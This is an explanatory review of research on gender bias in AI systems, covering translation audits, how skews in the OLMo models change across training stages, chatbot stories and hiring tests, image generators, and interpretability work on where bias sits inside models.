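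To get an individual's gender right, a system needs evidence about that person. *First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) uses the pronoun in the original sentence to improve translations from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. The system first translates the sentence as usual. It then adds versions with different grammatical genders, such as "la médica" beside "el médico", and the translation model scores them. Finally, it identifies the person the English pronoun refers to and selects the most likely translation that gives that person the matching gender.

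The table shows how often the translations had the right gender on a test adapted from coreference sentences. Each list had up to 20 candidates.

| Candidate list | How the system chooses | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Likeliest translation | 59.0% | 46.4% |
| With gender variants | Likeliest translation | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| Ordinary | Matching the pronoun | 72.9% | 60.2% |
| With gender variants | Matching the pronoun | 81.8% | 63.5% |

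Adding feminine versions to the list of candidate translations made almost no difference when the system still chose the most likely one. Choosing a translation that matched the pronoun helped even without those additions, so the model had often produced a correct translation but ranked it too low. BLEU scores on ordinary text hardly changed.

The method can also handle translations that are neither masculine nor feminine. When Saunders and colleagues placed one translation with neutral placeholders in each list, the system found it for 92% of sentences about a person referred to as "they". But the method still needs a model that can produce such translations.

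The weak point is again coreference resolution, the step that decides whom the pronoun refers to. When Saunders and colleagues supplied the correct person instead of using a program to find one, German accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.2%. A program that failed to link "she" to "manager" would pass that mistake to the translation system, which would then have no cue for the feminine word.

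## Measurements at each stage of language model training

To find which stage of training produced a skew, researchers need the training text and a copy of the model from each stage. Comparing a finished model's probabilities with its answers can't separate the stages, because those probabilities already reflect all of its training. Most companies release neither the text nor the copies, but the Allen Institute for AI releases both for its OLMo models. Researchers can use them to count how often an occupation appears with words for women in the training text and in each version's output.

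Most language models are first trained on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever passage it receives. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers to requests, and preference training follows. Two studies measured assumed gender across these stages, and their results differ for the base model.

### From the Dolma text to OLMo 7B

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B and Dolma, the text collection it was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted gendered words, such as "she" or "father", in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

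These counts are cruder than Bergsma and Lin's because they include gendered words that may not refer to the worker. In "The mechanic returned her car", "her" counts as a female word for "mechanic", although it probably refers to a customer.

Thaler and colleagues then generated over 3 million texts with the base model and two post-trained versions, using 23 prompts per occupation. They measured how far women's share of each occupation was from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. The table gives the average of this distance and the average change in women's share compared with the Dolma text.

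| | Average distance | Change in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma text | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After preference training | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

A distance of 0.25 means a 75 to 25 split, and 0.35 means an 85 to 15 split. The final version is as far from even as the text was, but its share of women is 27 points higher. The distance ignores which gender is ahead, so a reader who looked only at it could conclude that post-training had merely undone the skew the base model added.

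The base model's change looks more like a shift towards men than like sharpening. In personal care jobs, the distances imply that women's share fell from about 58% in the text to 52% in the output, whereas sharpening would have raised it. Of the 22 sectors in the study, only cleaning became more female.

The counting method may have exaggerated the change, though. Thaler and colleagues discarded any generated text that contained both male and female words, but didn't do this with Dolma. If every text had two gendered words, each with an independent 25% chance of being female, only 10% of the texts kept would be female. Words in a real text usually refer to the same few people, so the actual effect must be smaller, and the filtering can't explain the fall in personal care.

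The prompts also changed between stages. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", while the post-trained versions answered requests to describe a specific person in the job. The rise in women's share after fine-tuning therefore combines the effects of the training and the new prompts. Both post-trained versions received the same prompts, so the further rise of 16.6 points between them is better evidence that preference training increased the share.

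### OLMo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues compared four versions of the newer OLMo 3 7B. The fourth comes from an extra stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They chose 15 occupations from 84 job titles that were common in the fine-tuning data. Each version wrote 20 short life stories for every combination of occupation, education (university or not) and temperature (four settings), for a total of 9,600 stories.

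The prompts did not specify the main characters' gender, and a separate language model classified each one as male, female or unstated. On other stories, whose prompts specified the gender, this model's labels were correct 90.5% of the time.

The table shows the odds of a female character relative to the base model. The last two columns apply these ratios to an occupation that starts at 50% women and one that starts at 1%.

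| Version | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | From 50% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 2.3% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 3.1% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then multiplied the odds by 1.20 and the last stage by 1.13, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that these two increases could be due to chance. In OLMo 7B, however, preference training added almost as many percentage points as the stage before it.

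Occupation made a much bigger difference than the stage of training. The odds that the character was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, about the same for a doctor (1.10), and far lower for an engineer (0.23), a mechanic (0.016) and a carpenter (0.006). If 80% of the artists were women, these ratios would mean that 48% of the engineers and 2% of the carpenters were women. A university education doubled the odds that the character was a woman.

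The odds of a carpenter being female are so low that even when post-training triples them, the share of female carpenters stays near zero. The same tripling raises the share of women in an evenly split occupation by 26 points. This is how the model could write about women at rates above their share of employment in most occupations and still write about almost no female carpenters.

The odds ratios can't show whether post-training affected all occupations equally, because they were estimated on the assumption that it did. Testing that assumption would require a separate estimate for each occupation.

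### Why the two base models disagree

OLMo 7B's base model wrote about women less often than its training text did, and that text already under-represented them compared with the workforce. OLMo 3's base model, by contrast, wrote about women at a higher rate than their share of employment for nearly all of the 84 job titles, so the difference between the two results isn't due to which 15 job titles Gadhia and colleagues selected.

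The prompts are one likely cause. The OLMo 3 prompt introduced a personal narrative and listed gender among the missing details to fill in, while the OLMo 7B prompts were mostly bare sentence openings. A base model's choice of pronoun can depend heavily on such wording. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave four base models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and compared the probabilities of "She" and "He" as the next word. On average, a stereotyped setting multiplied the odds of the matching pronoun by about 1.9, compared with 2.2 when the person shopped there. Walking past a shop is almost no evidence of a person's gender, yet its effect was nearly as large as the effect of fine-tuning in OLMo 3.

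Asking a model for a story is probably not enough by itself to produce mostly female characters. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that men were 82% of the main characters in stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model without this kind of post-training.

The two OLMo models were also trained on different collections of text. If the newer collection contains more chatbot-written stories that favour female characters, the base model could have learned this skew before any post-training. This is speculation, since neither study counted such stories.

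The two studies also detected gender differently. Thaler and colleagues looked for gendered words, so they might not have counted a first-person story about a carpenter called Maria. Gadhia and colleagues used a classifier that could take the name into account. Running both base models on both sets of prompts, with one method of counting, would show which of these differences matters most.

### What the fine-tuning data can explain

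OLMo 3's fine-tuning data has about 2.1 million examples. Gadhia and colleagues counted 2.41 million female words in it and 2.24 million male ones, a difference of 7.7%. The odds are therefore 1.08, far too close to 1 to explain an odds ratio of 2.31. The occupations appeared mostly with men, which would predict a change in the opposite direction.

Neither count rules out the fine-tuning data as the cause. The occupation labels describe the users' requests, but fine-tuning normally trains a model to reproduce the answers. The word counts include gendered words of every kind, from family relationships to forms of address. A few stories about invented workers, most of them women, could affect this test more than all the other gendered words together. Counting the male and female characters in such stories would be a more direct check.

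In OLMo 7B's fine-tuning data, 61% of the pairings of occupations with gendered words were male and 39% were female. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this more balanced mixture explains the rise in women's share. The mixture could explain a move towards 50%, but a model that merely copied it would not write mostly about women.

The preference data better explains the later increase. Both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned towards men, but the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Preference training uses the contrast between the two, so data that is mostly about men can still push a model towards women.

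Even a small gender difference between accepted and rejected answers could have a large effect on the model. If the imbalance is the difference between the male and female shares, women's share was 43.6% in the accepted answers and 39.8% in the rejected ones. The odds of "female" were then 1.17 times as high in the accepted answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the training formula would turn that into an almost fivefold increase in the model's odds, and it would not stop the increase at an even split. Real answers differ in much more than gender, so this calculation shows only that the direction and rough size of the effect are plausible.

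Tracing a model's habits to individual training examples is harder still. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) searched the same OLMo 3 fine-tuning data for the source of 1,590 answers that the model gave repeatedly, such as "Monarch" when asked for a random butterfly. They could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. A stronger test of the gender effect would be to change the gender balance of the data and retrain the model, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues did with coreference systems.

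### How much of the ordering survives

In both OLMo studies, the post-trained versions wrote about women more often overall, but jobs such as construction and repair work still had some of the lowest shares of women. The ranking of other jobs is less stable, as Thaler and colleagues' results by sector show. In the table, the shares for the text are implied by the distances, and the other columns give the change from the text in percentage points.

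| Sector | Women in the text | Base | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 13% | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Transportation | 20% | −11 | +3 | +22 |
| Protective service | 21% | −10 | +4 | +27 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14 | −3 | +7 |
| Life and social science | 26% | −5 | +32 | +52 |

Engineering, transportation and protective service had almost the same share of women in the training text. In the final version of OLMo 7B, about 70% of engineers were women, while women still made up at most half of the other two sectors. Compared with the training text, the odds that a worker was a woman rose about tenfold in engineering but only twofold in construction, so a uniform shift does not describe OLMo 7B well. Post-training seems to have changed the share of women among scientists and engineers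 much more than among builders and mechanics, and the correlation between the model's shares and those in the training text became moderate to low.

The ordering was more stable in a test with pronouns. Sivakumar and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on WinoBias. Tuning made the biases somewhat smaller, but for Mistral and Falcon the occupations' bias scores before and after tuning correlated at more than 0.98. Tuning may therefore change which characters a model invents more than it changes the links between pronouns and jobs, but this is a guess because the two kinds of test used different models.

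Vo and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to distinguish a model's default answer from its underlying associations. They asked the four OLMo 3 versions to make thousands of arbitrary choices, 30 times each, and then asked the same questions in everyday settings. For example, instead of requesting a random butterfly, they asked which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation.

| Version | Questions with one dominant answer | Dominant answer survives rewording |
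|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.8% | 9.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.8% | 10.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 12.6% |

Both columns are percentages of all questions. An answer was dominant if it made up more than 65% of the responses. Post-training nearly tripled the number of dominant answers, but most of the new ones disappeared when the wording changed. Those that remained after rewording were more likely to match the base model's top answer.

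Vo and colleagues did not study gender. If occupations follow the same pattern, the association between carpenters and men would persist across many prompts, while some of the newer preference for female characters would depend on how the user asks for a story. Repeating the OLMo 3 experiment with 30 differently worded prompts would test this.

### Sampling settings

Thaler and colleagues compared four ways of sampling words, including temperatures of 1 and 0.7. Sampling method and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share for every version of OLMo 7B. Gadhia and colleagues found a larger effect in OLMo 3, where each increase of one standard deviation in temperature multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71. Lowering the temperature from the highest they used (1.0) to the lowest (0.2) multiplied the odds by about 2.6, slightly more than the effect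 of supervised fine-tuning.

These results are compatible because shares differ so widely between occupations that a setting can explain little of the total variation and still noticeably affect the share for a particular job. Gadhia and colleagues also tested much lower temperatures.

A lower temperature presumably raised women's share because women were already the more likely choice in many of the 15 occupations. For carpenters, it should have lowered women's share. The analysis used a single temperature effect for all occupations, so it can't confirm this.

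### Evidence from inside the models

Some researchers look for the parts of a model that produce stereotyped answers. If those parts are also useful for other tasks, that would help explain why so much of the stereotyping remains after post-training.

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared how OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B handle stereotypes, such as linking "nurse" to "she", and facts about word meaning, such as linking "sister" to "she". For each task, they found the smallest set of Llama's internal connections that could reproduce most of the model's behaviour, then tested that set on the other tasks. The connections selected for stereotypes recovered most of Llama's performance on facts, and vice versa.

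They then switched off individual neurons, the small units whose activity the model combines to make a prediction. The table shows the average probability that Llama gave to the expected gender after they switched off the neurons most important for stereotyped answers.

| Neurons switched off | Stereotypes | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 79.9% |

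Switching off 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes but also damaged the model's ability to identify a sister as female. On the stereotype questions, the lost probability went to neutral words such as "person" instead of to the opposite gender. If only stereotypes had been tested, the intervention would have looked successful. This result doesn't prove that ordinary post-training has the same trade-off, since training can adjust many connections slightly instead of switching off a few neurons completely.

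It is also unclear where in a model the bias lies. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that most studies place the neurons linked to bias in the final layers, though some models also have them in early ones. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest differences between biased and neutral answers elsewhere, in groups of attention heads, which control how much the model uses each earlier word. Some of these groups were in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

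Pearman and colleagues tested whether asking a model to reason step by step removes gender bias. They used questions that couldn't be answered from the text, so the correct response was always to say so. The instruction raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one test from 43% to 76%, but on another it lowered the accuracy of QwQ, a model trained for reasoning, from 85% to 68%. The instruction also made attention to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words more balanced.

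Pearman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bias remained inside the models, because small classifiers could still detect it in their internal activity. But the classifiers were predicting which answer the model would choose, so their success shows that the choice was detectable before the model answered. That is weaker evidence that an association between gender and occupation had survived.

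A more direct approach is to change a model's internal activity and measure how the output changes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) identified a pattern of activity that distinguished statements by experts from statements by beginners. Adding this pattern to Gemma 2 2B raised the proportion of job applicants the model accepted from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the proportion to 24.8%.

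Fuentes and Mueller argue that such patterns can reveal biases that a model's answers don't show. In their experiments, users' descriptions of themselves sometimes changed the expertise pattern without much effect on the reading level of the answers. But when they averaged over 20 professions, they found no significant difference in the pattern between users who called themselves men and those who called themselves women.

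## Audits of translation systems, chatbots and image generators

An audit tests a finished system from the outside. The auditor sends it many similar requests, such as sentences to translate or stories to write, and counts the women and men in the answers. These counts give the output share that users get, even when a company publishes neither its training text nor its model's probabilities. In the University of Washington's (2026) description of one study, its senior author says of commercial models that "we can only poke at them from the outside".

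An auditor can't tell from the share of women in a system's outputs which stage caused a skew, and faults at different stages need different fixes. Suppose a chatbot writes 75 stories about managers and all 75 managers are men. It may have given women a probability of 38.5% and always chosen the more likely gender. Or it may have given women a probability of 1% and sampled, in which case there was a 47% chance that none of the 75 managers would be a woman.

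### Translating from languages without "he" and "she"

Hungarian has one pronoun, "ő", for both men and women, so a translator into English usually has to choose between "he" and "she", even when the text doesn't indicate gender. Translating job titles from English into French or Greek raises the same problem, because most titles in those languages have masculine and feminine forms, and the articles and adjectives around them change too. English can use "they", but French and Greek often have no natural neutral wording.

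In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) used Google Translate to turn sentences such as the Hungarian "ő egy" ("he/she is a") followed by a job title into English. They tested 1,019 job titles in 12 languages with genderless pronouns. Of the translations, 11.8% had a feminine pronoun, 58.9% a masculine one and 15.9% a neutral one, and the rest had no identifiable pronoun. Feminine pronouns therefore made up about 17% of the masculine and feminine pronouns combined, while women's average share of employment in these jobs was 35.9%.

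The table shows the output shares for some categories of job.

| Category | Employment share | Output share |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 12% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4.0% | 8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 3% |
| Management | 39.8% | 14% |
| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 31% |
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 36% |

These averages look moderate only because they combine many all-or-nothing results. Google Translate returned one translation per sentence, so for each job title in each language, the share of translations with a given gender was either 0% or 100%.

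The output share varied widely by source language, from about 38% for Finnish and 37% for Hungarian to 4% for Turkish and close to 0% for Japanese. The same jobs were tested in each language, so differences between occupations can't explain this. The cause could be the training text for each language, the wording of the test sentences or the words used for the jobs. The Hungarian example for "nurse" is "ápolónő", which contains the word for "woman", so "she" was the right translation.

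A later test of four commercial services found similar results for Turkish. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) reports that the services chose feminine pronouns for 1.1% (Google) to 5.1% (Systran) of occupations. They almost never chose feminine pronouns for jobs in which women are a minority, but consistently did for nurses, fashion designers and beauticians.

### When the sentence states the gender

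A masculine translation of an ambiguous sentence isn't wrong in itself. To count real errors, *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) combined the Winogender and WinoBias sentences into a translation test. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun shows that the doctor is a woman, so the Spanish translation should have "la doctora". Six systems translated the 3,888 sentences, and a program checked the gender of each job title. The program agreed with human readers 87% of the time, compared with 90% agreement among the readers themselves.

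The table shows four of the results. Both gaps are differences in F1 score.

| System and language | Correct gender | Masculine minus feminine | Stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |

Google's Spanish and Hebrew results were only slightly better than always using the masculine form, which would have been right in 47% of the sentences. Microsoft's German translations were the most accurate and showed no overall preference for men, but relied heavily on stereotypes.

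Auditors can narrow down the cause of an error by changing the input, even though they can't look inside the system. Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before women's job titles and "handsome" before men's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. So the service could produce many of the missing feminine forms but had failed to use the pronoun. In one Spanish translation, it called a baker "el panadero" (masculine) and then referred to the same baker as "ella" ("she").

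### Job titles that get only one gender

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough audit of ambiguous job titles. A language model wrote 9,805 short English texts covering 436 occupations. The texts were meant to leave the worker's gender unstated, and experts removed any that revealed it. Six systems translated the texts into French and Greek. A language model then labelled the gender of each translated job title with at least 98% accuracy.

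On average, a system used only one gender for 293 of the 436 occupations, or 67%. It used the same gender in more than 80% of the texts for 374 occupations (86%), and only about 30 occupations had a reasonably even mix. Some of the 293 may not be completely one-sided, since each occupation had only about 22 texts. If a system used the feminine form 5% of the time, it would have about a one-in-three chance of never using it in 22 texts.

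Most of the one-sided occupations were masculine. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also grouped occupations by how masculine or feminine respondents to a 1975 survey considered them. The table shows the share of feminine forms in the French translations, calculated from the published scores.

| System | Jobs seen as masculine | Jobs seen as neutral | Jobs seen as feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
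| Google Translate | 2% | 2.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.5% | 7% | 61.5% |
| M2M100 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 29% |
| NLLB, larger version | 10.5% | 16.5% | 59.5% |

Jobs people see as neutral came out nearly as masculine as jobs they see as masculine. A shift towards men followed by argmax would produce this pattern. Miners, judges, visual artists and secondary school teachers came out as men, while nurses and midwives came out mostly as women.

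The larger version of NLLB, an open translation model, was the exception. It gave more than 90 occupations a fairly even mixture of genders in each language, while the smaller version did so for 15 or fewer. The larger version evidently made more use of the differences between the texts, though the audit can't show why.

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compare each system with a baseline using the formula

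score = (observed share − baseline share) / baseline share

A score of 1 for masculine forms means that a system used them twice as often as the baseline. The systems used masculine forms between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as expected from French and Greek employment figures. Because the score is relative to the baseline, it can become very large when the baseline is small. More than 90% of administrative and specialised secretaries in France are women, but most of the systems used masculine forms for them over 80% of the time. Since men make up less than 10% of these secretaries, the score for those systems is at least 7.

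The translations correlated slightly more closely with the 1975 survey than with current employment. For EuroLLM's Greek translations, for example, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.64. The differences were often smaller, and the comparison covers only 59 groups of occupations, so no single result is convincing. But Farkas and Németh (*How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, 2020) reached the same conclusion about Google's translations from Hungarian, using a Hungarian survey of how people see various jobs. They also found bias against both genders, though more often against women.

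### Showing both forms

In December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues released their results, Google Translate began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some ambiguous requests. Google explained that offering only one had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". Prates and colleagues welcomed the change but noted that it covered few languages and had no non-binary option.

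For a sentence about one person, showing both gendered forms removes the forced choice and gives every occupation an output share of 50%. Longer texts are harder because the number of versions doubles with each person of unknown gender. In one example from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, a doctor, a nurse, a chief executive, a secretary, a plumber and a cleaner walk into a bar, which gives 64 possible translations. Google Translate's single Greek version made the nurse, secretary and cleaner women and the doctor, chief executive and plumber men.

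The option also helps only if someone looks at both translations. If a program passes the first one to the next stage of a pipeline, their order determines the gender. The later audits mostly collected one translation per text, so they don't measure how often users now see both forms or which one they choose.

Chatbots can offer gender alternatives in any language, but may not unless asked. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) tested ChatGPT on 50 English sentences without asking for alternatives. In 45 cases, the Italian translation had a gender error or left out a valid alternative. For example, ChatGPT translated "boss" only as "capo", the masculine form. Two of the 45 were outright errors, and both used a masculine form where the sentence required a feminine one.

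### Stories about workers

Chatbots' stories often have the opposite skew. Chen and colleagues asked ten language models to write the opening of a story about a worker and include the main character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. A program inferred the characters' gender from their names and was right for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's characters. Averaged over the occupations, men's share was 14 to 29 percentage points lower than in the US workforce. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. The 35 are probably only the occupations in which all ten models reached 80%, because the median occupation was more than 80% female in every model. Even lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women.

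The models still ranked the occupations in an order similar to those found in employment figures and in a 2003 survey of how people perceive the jobs. Chen and colleagues measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Averaged over the ten models, tau was 0.56 for employment and 0.65 for perceptions, so about 78% of pairs matched the employment ranking and 82% matched the perceptions. The difference is modest, but all ten models matched the perceptions more closely.

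The most male-dominated jobs have changed least. In the OLMo 3 stories that Gadhia and colleagues studied, carpenters and mechanics were still nearly all men. Users who ask for a story about a lawyer and users who ask for one about a carpenter could therefore form opposite impressions of the same model.

The preference for women doesn't extend to every kind of story. In a study that the University of Washington describes, six models completed a text about a talking animal, such as a bear that says it must go to the river. Of 23,800 animals, 57% had no gender or were "it", 41% were male and 2% were female. Less than 5% of the gendered animals were female. Cats were female more often than the other six animals, but still only 7% of the time.

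Both tests included GPT-4o, and also OLMo 3 if Gadhia and colleagues' experiment is counted. So the female skew in stories about workers can't be a general tendency to make characters female. The researchers suspect that companies train their models to stay neutral when gender is unclear, which would explain why many animals were called "it". But that neutrality seems to have replaced female animals much more than male ones. In an earlier version of the test with 1,300 people, every animal was also more often male, so the models may have started with a human habit.

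### Stories and sentences that state the gender

In *Job Unfair*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models the beginning of a sentence about a worker whose gender was stated, and had them continue it. This test can show whether a model keeps to the stated gender, but not how often it would write about men or women when no gender is given. Two people checked 4,500 of the texts by hand.

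The models changed the worker's gender in 0.33% of the English texts and 36.6% of the Italian ones, so an audit only in English would have missed nearly all of the problem. None of these errors affected a man, and most of them turned a woman or a person of unstated gender into a man. If the sample contained masculine, feminine and neutral forms equally often, the models must have changed the gender in about 55% of the Italian texts with feminine or neutral forms. Some of these errors occurred because the models often failed to interpret the neutral forms, which use an asterisk, as in "avvocat*" for a lawyer.

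Texts that use the correct gender can still contain stereotypes. In the English sample, 4% of the texts about women discussed their appearance, compared with 1% of those about men. "Woman" was among the words most characteristic of the texts about women for every model, while "man" was missing from the corresponding lists for men. Models trained to follow instructions were less likely than base models to mention motherhood.

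### Hiring

In hiring tests, women often do slightly better than men. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns and asked, in separate requests, how qualified the applicant was, whether to hire the person and what salary to offer. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with an identical résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified.

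If equal numbers of men and women applied, that preference would make women about 53% of the people hired. This is far from all-or-nothing, partly because the models judged each applicant separately and could accept several. But if there were only one vacancy, and a model always scored a woman a tenth of a point above an identical man, an employer who hired the top scorer would always choose the woman.

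Five of the seven models nevertheless offered women less money. The difference averaged under three cents on the dollar across all industries, and the largest gap was 11 cents, for consulting jobs in the Mistral model. Telling the models to be fair or to explain their answers didn't reliably reduce the differences, but asking for explanations lowered the chance of being hired by 15% to 40%.

The tests used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. JobFair, a 2024 test that Gadhia and colleagues cite, offers some support for the direction of the results. In that test, commercial models ranked women's résumés above men's in several industries.

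Audits that use identical résumés also miss any bias that enters while a résumé is being written. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that online media and language models portray women as younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no such difference in the workforce. Walsh, writing for UC Berkeley, reports that ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés for the study and made the women 1.6 years younger on average, with less work experience. It also rated older men as more qualified. A woman who drafts her résumé with a chatbot could therefore lose more at that stage than she gains from another chatbot's preference for women.

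### Successive image generators

Image generators have stayed closer to the old pattern. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of open models, using 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. A face-recognition program classified each person as a man or a woman, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures. That check was small, but its result is reassuring given the size of the differences.

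| Model | Men in the pictures | Women's share below the workforce | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 28.9 points |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 32.5 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 29.1 points |

The newest model, SD 3 Medium, depicted the most women, but its occupations were as far from an even gender split as the oldest model's. It showed a majority of women in seven of the ten jobs that are mostly female in the workforce, while the earlier models did so in two to four. Men made up 98% of its pilots, compared with between 80% and 88% in the earlier models.

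At least 94% of the programmers, construction workers, firefighters and engineers in each of the four models' images were male. Scientists were between 1% and 18% female, compared with 48% in the workforce. That 48% combines physicists (about 20% women), biologists (about 50%) and psychologists (about 75%). If "a scientist" in a picture usually means a physicist, the model at 18% was close to the real share, but the model at 1% was still far below it.

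The largest gaps reflect a shift towards men rather than an exaggeration of the workforce's existing skew. Women made up 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's images, compared with 92% in the workforce, and 17% of the teachers in SD 2.1's images, compared with 74% in the workforce. The shift may have arisen in training, or the training pictures may already have had the same skew.

Seshadri and colleagues, who objected to comparing mismatched prompts and captions, found that women made up 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions, like the prompts, left gender out. *Newer Is Not Fairer* puts women's share of employed engineers at 16%, and the four models it tested produced 3% to 4%. Roughly half of the gap between employment and the generated images may therefore come from the training pictures rather than from anything the models added. This estimate is rough because the two studies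 used different prompts and model versions.

The objection limits what an audit can show about causes, but the gap between the pictures and the workforce remains. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer gets a man about 97% of the time, whichever stage causes the skew.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* also reports that the newer models are more sensitive to wording. Across five phrasings of a prompt, the standard deviation of men's share rose from 9.6 points in SD 1.5 to 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. But each phrasing had only 20 pictures. If the true share of men was 80%, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, so noise may account for much of this sensitivity.

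### The cost of correcting a translation

Output shares help predict who will have to make corrections, though they don't measure harm directly. Suppose a woman translates her work history into French from an English text that never mentions her gender. In Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 used masculine forms for 93.5% of such job titles. At that rate, she would have to correct about 14 titles out of 15, while a man with the same history would correct about one. Correcting a title can also mean changing its article and any adjectives.

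Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues cite *What the Harm?*, a 2024 study by Savoldi, Papi and colleagues that measured how much editing translations need by using human participants instead of estimating it from error rates. Feminine translations needed more editing than masculine ones. Only someone who reads the language can make these edits. A woman who can't read French might send the translation to an employer without knowing that it describes a man.
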